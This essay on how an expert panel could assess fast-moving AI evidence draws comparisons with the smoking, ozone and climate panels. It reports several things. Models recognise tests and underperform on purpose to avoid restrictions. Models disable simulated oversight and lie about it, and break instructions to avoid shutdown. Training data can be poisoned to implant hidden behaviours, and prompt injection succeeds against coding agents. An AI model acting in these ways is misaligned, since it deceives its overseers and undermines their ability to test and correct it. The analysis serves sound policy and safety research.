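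Cyberattacks show how quickly AI capabilities can change after a report's evidence cutoff. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report, which used evidence published before December 2025, said that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In April, developers began using a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws in widely used software. Within a few weeks, these models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The UN panel reported that the new models had a success rate of 83.1% on a test of AI agents' ability to reproduce known flaws, compared with 66.6% for the previous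 generation and 22.6% a year earlier.

The February report was accurate when completed, but an official who relied on it in May would have badly underestimated what the best models could do. The UN panel also had to rely on dated evidence. It reported that AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks, and noted that models had improved since those results came out.

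Some findings last longer than others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that an attacker could implant a hidden behaviour in a model by adding as few as 250 documents to its training data, apparently whatever the model's size. This is a weakness in how developers train models, so the finding may hold for years. The February report's statement that AI agents could not yet plan and book travel described only the agents of the time. Claims about what AI cannot do are the most dangerous to leave uncorrected, because people treat them as reassurance.

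A panel could therefore keep its long report for findings that change slowly and put test scores in short updates, each marked with the date of the evidence and a date for rechecking it. It could also publish an update before the next edition if, for example, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

Faster publication leaves less time for review. The IPCC's three rounds of review alone take at least 22 weeks in total, long enough for task length to grow by about two-thirds at the slower rate. An AI panel doesn't have time for that, but it could still hold one short round on its most consequential claims, including any it borrows from the other AI panel.

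### Evidence that belongs to companies

The most important evidence on AI belongs to the companies that make it, and some of the most capable systems are not on sale. By contrast, researchers could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and the Ozone Trends Panel could obtain and reanalyse ozone readings because government agencies ran most of the instruments.

Developers know what data they used for training, what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the work either, because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has multiplied by about three and a half each year since 2020.

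In April 2026, AI models found software flaws, but the developers gave only selected organisations access to those models. The UN panel's account cites Anthropic's own announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla. Both may be entirely accurate, and a real flaw in OpenBSD is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But the panel could not find out for itself how often the models failed, or what else they could do.

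Neither AI body has legal power to demand such information. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, and that it could collect public information when they refused. This would probably work best for facts that companies are happy to share. A panel could add some pressure by publishing what it asked each company for and what it received. Readers would then know whether evidence was missing because nobody had studied a question or because a company had declined to answer it.

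EU law will require providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to report serious incidents, and a panel could use those reports even if it had no powers of its own.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass on the rest. Participants in the 2026 workshop pointed to a precedent in aviation. Companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator, so NASA, which does not regulate them, runs a reporting system that collects it. People report more freely when the organisation receiving the information can't punish them for it.

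Government AI institutes are the obvious candidates to supply a panel with test results, since some already test models before release. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, on the steps a system would need to take to copy itself to new computers. Both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. This kind of comparison is more useful to a panel than two company reports, because the same people ran the same tests on both models. Institutes could also repeat a company's test and state how much access they had.

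The institutes have limits too. The UN panel found that developers choose most of the test results that governments see. Governments may also keep the most alarming results secret for security reasons. If an institute gives a panel only a summary, readers can't check the evidence behind it. Two institutes in different countries could reduce that problem by examining the same confidential data and each stating publicly whether the data supported the panel's claim.

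### Tests that models may recognise

Even with full access, a panel would have trouble interpreting test results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in use. They report that training language models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests hardly changed.

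Results from different tests are also hard to combine. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cited developers' published figures showing that attackers given ten tries could trick a model with hidden instructions about half the time. In July 2026 the UN panel reported that attackers had succeeded in up to 84% of attempts against widely used coding agents. The first figure is the chance of success within ten tries and the second is the highest success rate per attempt. They also come from different systems, so the higher second figure does not show that defences had weakened.

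Older tests lose their value when models have seen the answers in their training data, or when models score so close to 100% that the test can no longer show which is better.

Some models can detect when someone is testing them, a problem with no real parallel in the earlier cases. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning before answering that the questions might be a test of its alignment, and it raised the idea of doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not use it.

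The satellite instruments that measured ozone were also faulty, but measuring the atmosphere did not change how it behaved. The Ozone Trends Panel could check the satellites against ground instruments, and AI researchers need a similar second way to check their measurements. The UN panel describes two candidates. One is to track how a model behaves after release, with real users and tasks. The other is to look inside the model for patterns of activity associated with dishonest answers. Both are limited by access, because tracking requires usage data from companies and outsiders can rarely look inside the models.

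For now, a panel could report, with every important test result, who ran the test, how many attempts they made, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. Even if the panel is barred from doing new experiments itself, it could ask an institute to run a missing comparison, as William Cochran asked Cuyler Hammond to do for the 1964 committee.

### Disagreement about events that have not happened

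By 1962, lung cancer had killed many smokers, and the dispute was about the cause. The largest disagreements about AI, by contrast, concern events that have no precedent, above all a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices.

Bengio and Hinton fear an AI catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses such fears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly, which would give people time to notice and correct failures. All five know the research well, so giving them more papers to read is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

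Climate scientists also make claims about the future, but they can calculate much of it from known physics. When they could not, as with the sliding of the ice sheets, the IPCC left the danger out of its main range for projected sea-level rise. No comparable theory predicts what an AI system with new abilities will do, so a panel that reported only what it could calculate would leave out nearly everything that experts disagree about.

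The 2026 AI Safety Report divides the question of loss of control into parts, much as the five criteria of 1964 divided the question of cause. AI systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts who disagree about extinction may still agree that today's systems have some of the abilities, that evidence on the tendency comes mostly from laboratories, and that companies are giving AI agents more access to computers. They can also say in advance what result would change their minds about each part.

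A panel could go further and ask members to write down their forecasts privately before discussing them, as the IPCC suggests to its authors, and then publish the whole range. If the forecasts were about whether specific events would happen within a year or two, readers could later check whose were most accurate. This would show whose view of the next few years deserved more trust, which is what officials can use soonest, though it would not settle whether AI might cause human extinction.

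### One finding under three procedures

Both AI bodies report that AI systems have broken their instructions in laboratory tests, but they word the finding differently.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had "disabled simulated oversight mechanisms" and, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues called these examples relatively simple. They added that models which behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

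In July the UN panel wrote in its executive summary that laboratory tests had shown AI systems breaking "their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". It did not mention the instruction to succeed at all costs, the simulated setting or that the systems usually failed. It also attributed a purpose to the systems, avoiding shutdown, which the February sentence does not. The summary cites no study for the claim, so the two panels may have been referring to different experiments. A similar sentence in the body of the report cites a 2024 survey of research on AI deception.

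The UN panel's version is easier to remember than the more exact February version, which few people will repeat in a speech. But the panel's version is also easier to misread, and a minister could take it to mean that ordinary AI products resist being switched off.

None of the older panels has considered AI, so the sentences in the table below are invented to illustrate what their procedures would probably produce.

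| Procedure | Sentence it might publish |
|---|---|
| The 1964 committee | AI systems can disable oversight in laboratory tests when told to pursue a goal at all costs. It is not established that they do so in ordinary use, but it is more prudent to prepare for this than to wait for proof. |
| Ozone Trends Panel | In [number] of [number] repeated trials on [number] models, the system disabled simulated oversight. Without the words "at all costs", it did so in [number]. |
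| IPCC | Some AI systems have disabled simulated oversight in controlled experiments (high confidence). There is low confidence that this result applies to systems in use. |

The 1964 committee would have excluded almost everyone who had published on the subject. Its ten members would then have applied their criteria. Consistency would mean that different laboratories got the result with different models. Strength would mean how much more often models disabled oversight when it blocked their goal than when it did not. Coherence would mean that the result fitted what researchers know about training, which can reward a model for finding loopholes. The members would probably have accepted the laboratory finding but declined to extend it to ordinary use, because all ten had to agree. They might have added separate advice on what to assume in the meantime, as they did for heart disease.

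An AI panel modeled on the Ozone Trends Panel would ask for the records of every trial, including those in which nothing happened. It would include a company scientist, repeat the tests in the same way on many models, and check the tests for faults. The most likely fault is the wording of the instruction, since a model told to succeed at all costs may just be following that instruction. This procedure would give the most useful answer, but it depends on companies' cooperation. The Ozone Trends Panel also took 17 months, and developers would probably replace the tested models in that time.

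IPCC authors would have reviewed the published studies and attached a level of confidence to each half of the finding. Government delegates would then have gone through the sentence word by word. Countries with large AI companies might have asked to add the words "some", "simulated" and "controlled", and other countries might have asked to mention who would be harmed. The summary would probably have grown longer without becoming false, and the United States and China, if they had taken part, would have found it harder to dismiss later. Some readers would still have taken "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

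An AI panel could borrow from all three. Government institutes could repeat the trials on current models in a few weeks. The panel could then give separate verdicts on what happens in the laboratory and in ordinary use, each with a confidence level, and state the exact instruction the model received. This would add three or four sentences to a summary, which is reasonable for a finding this important.

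### Whether a panel can ease the evidence dilemma

All four difficulties contribute to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma is harder for AI because systems change within months, while researchers need time to study their effects and legislators often need years to pass a law.

Governments faced a milder version of this problem when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists knew what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They could act on incomplete evidence partly because the treaty required regular reviews of the controls, so any that proved too strict or too weak could be changed.

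The UN panel lists ways to improve testing and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Better tests and access to companies' data would shorten the wait for evidence. A panel can also tell governments which decisions they could reverse later. A legislature can repeal a rule requiring companies to report incidents if it proves useless, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot recall them. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards. Waiting a year for better evidence therefore carries a different risk in each case, and a panel can explain this without recommending either policy.

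Conditional findings would also help. In his foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises stronger safeguards if its model reaches a stated level of ability. Governments could adopt rules like these before they agree on when, or whether, models will reach that level. A panel could then report whether a model had reached it. That question is narrower than how dangerous AI is, and people with different fears could answer it together.

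A panel can't tell governments how much risk to accept, and it can make the dilemma worse by giving a government that does not want to act a reason to wait for the next report. Some officials probably supported the creation of the IPCC hoping to delay action this way. Panel members can make such delay harder to justify by stating, next to each gap in the evidence, what study would fill it and how long the study would take. If the study would take ten years, or if only the disaster itself would settle the question, governments will know that they would still have to decide without the evidence after the next report.
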